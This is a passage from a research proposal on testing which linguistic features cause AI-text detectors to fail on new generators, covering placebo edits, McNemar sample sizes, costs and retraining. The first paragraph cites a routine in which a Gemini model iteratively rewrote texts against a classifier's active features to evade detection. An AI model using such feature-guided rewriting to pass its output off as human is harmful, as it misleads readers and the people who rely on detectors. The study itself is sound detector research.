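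Language models often remove a feature only partly, so the researchers should measure it after each edit and request another edit if the feature is still far from its target. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar routine for whole documents. A Gemini model rewrote AI texts up to three times, with a new list of the classifier's active features each time, and changed the classification of 60 to 100 per cent of them. A plain request to make the text more human changed at most 8.7 per cent. That routine was meant to fool the classifier, but it would also suit editing a single feature, provided the placebo goes through the same number of rounds.

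Two features may also matter only together. To test this for past tense and "it", the researchers would restore each feature separately and then both in the same text. Suppose the detection rate is 80 per cent with the placebo, 81 with past tense restored, 82 with "it" restored and 92 with both. Restoring both raises the rate by 12 points, but the separate effects add up to only 3, so the other 9 come from the combination. Passive voice and short sentences in the news articles would be a good second pair to test.

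### The share of the gap that closes

The main outcome is the share of the generalisation gap that closes:

share closed = (accuracy on restored texts − accuracy on placebo texts) / (accuracy in the training condition − accuracy on the original test texts)

Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of Qwen's reviews and 78 per cent of Llama's. After the researchers restore the past tense in Llama's reviews, it catches 85 per cent of them, and after the placebo edit it catches 80 per cent. If the false positive rate is constant, every change in accuracy is half the change in the detection rate, so the halves cancel when calculating the share of the gap closed, which is (85 − 80)/(98 − 78), or 25 per cent. A comparison with the original texts would give 35 per cent, because it includes the effect of editing itself.

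If the detector catches about 80 per cent of the reversed texts, the gain disappeared with the feature, which suggests that the feature caused it. If it catches 84 per cent, most of the gain remained, and something else in the first rewrite probably caused it.

The secondary outcome is the average change in the detector's logit, since many edits will move a score without carrying it across the threshold.

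The researchers would train RoBERTa and DeBERTa five times each under each training condition. For the statistical test, the five detectors of one architecture would vote on each text. The researchers should also report the share closed for every run, because a vote can hide a detector that relies on a different cue.

Using both architectures would also test the study's claim that they rely on different features. Xia and colleagues infer this from the correlation for "it", which is higher with RoBERTa than with DeBERTa. If the claim is right, restoring "it" in the same texts should close more of RoBERTa's gap than of DeBERTa's.

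### How many texts the experiment needs

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. It works equally well for one classifier and two versions of each text. The test ignores texts with the same verdict on both versions and compares the numbers that changed in each direction:

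χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of texts that the detector classifies correctly only in the restored version, and n₂ is the number it classifies correctly only in the placebo version. If n₁ is 80 and n₂ is 40 in a sample of 800 texts, χ² is 13.3 and the p-value is about 0.0003.

The required number of pairs depends on the share of verdicts that differ between the versions, d, and the net change, δ. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives the formula

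n = [(z₁ × √d + z₂ × √(d − δ²)) / δ]²

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size. At the 5 per cent level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 per cent power z₂ is 0.84. Suppose 15 per cent of the verdicts differ, 10 per cent in favour of the restored version and 5 per cent against it, so that δ is 0.05. Then

n = [(1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384) / 0.05]² ≈ 470

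Five features and two architectures make ten tests. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.5 per cent, which raises z₁ to 2.81 and n to about 800.

These are 800 texts of one class. For the first four rows of the table of conditions, the main test would use AI texts. For news, it would use whichever class produces more errors in a pilot experiment.

The assumptions about d and δ matter a great deal, and Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of values.

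| Verdicts that differ | Net change | Pairs for one test | Pairs for ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 points | 120 | 200 |
| 15% | 5 points | 470 | 800 |
| 30% | 5 points | 940 | 1,590 |
| 15% | 2 points | 2,940 | 4,990 |

The pilot could use the validation texts, about 500 per class in each condition, to estimate how often verdicts differ. Card and colleagues found that such estimates predict the rate on new data well when both sets come from the same distribution. Among models submitted to a question-answering benchmark, agreement rates on validation and test data had a correlation of 0.99.

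A net change of 5 points may be optimistic. Professional editing, which changes many features at once, changed the false positive rates in Park and colleagues' study by −10.7 to +5.8 points, and changing a single feature may well have a smaller effect. With all 1,000 test texts of one class and ten tests, the smallest change the experiment could detect with 80 per cent power is about 4.5 points. It would find features that explain much of a gap, but could easily miss one that accounts for 2 points.

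A smaller experiment would also exaggerate the effects it detected. If the true net change were 2 points and the researchers used 470 pairs, a single test at the 5 per cent level would detect the change only a fifth of the time. When it did, the estimate would be at least 3.5 points, because a smaller estimate would not be significant if 15 per cent of verdicts differed.

Pairing makes the experiment much more efficient because a detector's verdicts on two versions of the same text should usually correlate strongly. In an example from Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a test with 100 pairs has 35 per cent power when the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.2, and 87 per cent when it is 0.8. The choice of test matters less, although *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact conditional McNemar test has considerably less power than the ordinary one.

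### Retraining on balanced data

The experiment so far leaves the detectors unchanged. To test whether different training data would help, the researchers would edit the 1,500 AI texts in each training set until the feature is as common as in the human texts, then train new detectors. The generator of the AI texts would make the edits, and the human texts would stay as they are. The new detectors could not use the feature's frequency to separate the classes.

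A control group of detectors would train on AI texts with placebo edits. Both groups would then classify the original test texts, and the difference in their accuracy would be the effect of balancing the feature. Each group would need five training runs per architecture.

### What it would cost

The main edits require 24,000 rewrites, with three edited versions of each text for each of five features and 800 texts from each class. The two combinations add 9,600 and the training data 15,000, for a total of 48,600. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o produce 50,000 rewrites of film reviews.

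An allowance of 1,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens per rewrite is generous for reviews and abstracts, but news articles are longer. With that allowance, the total at the batch rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* would be about $255 with GPT-4o, $282 with the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and $28 with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's price is low partly because OpenAI cut it by roughly 80 per cent in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Repeated attempts at an edit could triple these figures, and so could models that produce extra tokens while reasoning.

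These prices are only a guide, since Llama and Qwen would make many of the edits, possibly on the researchers' own hardware. Human editing would probably cost more. If an editor needs ten minutes per version, two versions of 100 texts take 33 hours, or about $1,000 at $30 an hour.

The experiment needs 130 detectors, 30 for the main part and 100 for the retraining. Xia and colleagues used about 400 GPU hours for 336 detectors, so 130 similar ones should take about 155 GPU hours.

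### Possible results

A non-significant result alone does not show that a feature has no effect. The researchers could call a feature ineffective if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the gap in detection rate that it closes lies entirely below 20 per cent. With 800 pairs and a 20-point gap, a feature with no effect would meet this standard about 83 per cent of the time. If the interval includes both zero and values above 20 per cent, the result is inconclusive.

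The researchers should also decide which features count as correlated before they edit any texts. The published coefficients include both correlated and uncorrelated cases. For "we" across prompts, the coefficient is 0.108 with RoBERTa, which is low but significant, and 0.014 with DeBERTa.

| Correlated with accuracy? | Does restoring it close the gap? | Meaning for the explanation | Meaning for repair |
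|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature caused part of the failure, as large as the share closed | Balance the feature in the training data, if the retraining results agree |
| Yes | No | The feature changed along with the real cause | Leave it alone and look for what changed with it |
| No | Yes | The correlation missed a cause | Treat it like a correlated cause |
| No | No | The feature explains little of this gap | Spend the effort elsewhere |

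A feature in the second row could still help predict failures, as long as it keeps changing along with the cause. The result in the third row is quite possible, because losses that are equal in both directions cancel out in the published correlations.

The retraining results can differ from the others. If restoring a feature closes half the gap but balancing it in training doesn't close the gap at all, the new detectors have probably learned another shortcut. If balancing the feature helps and restoring it does not, balancing is a useful repair, but its success isn't evidence that the feature caused the original failures.

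### What the design cannot settle

Some features can't be changed without changing others. Replacing "we show" with "this paper shows" avoids adding a passive, but it adds a noun and changes the verb form, so the experiment would measure the effect of the whole replacement. Past tense would be particularly awkward to change in news, where few articles describe finished events in the present tense. If a detector classifies an article differently after it is rewritten in the present tense, the cause may be that the text now reads oddly.

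The results would also apply only to these generators, and a newer model may differ from them in other features. To test a newer model, the researchers would have to generate new texts, but they could repeat the experiment with only the features that had closed a substantial share of the gap.

Unmeasured causes are the hardest problem, because researchers can only test the causes they think of. If the five features together close 30 per cent of a gap, the experiment does not explain the other 70. One possible cause is the presence of a title, like the one that opens Llama's 1-shot CoT review of the antenna. Researchers could easily test this as well by adding titles to the 0-shot reviews.
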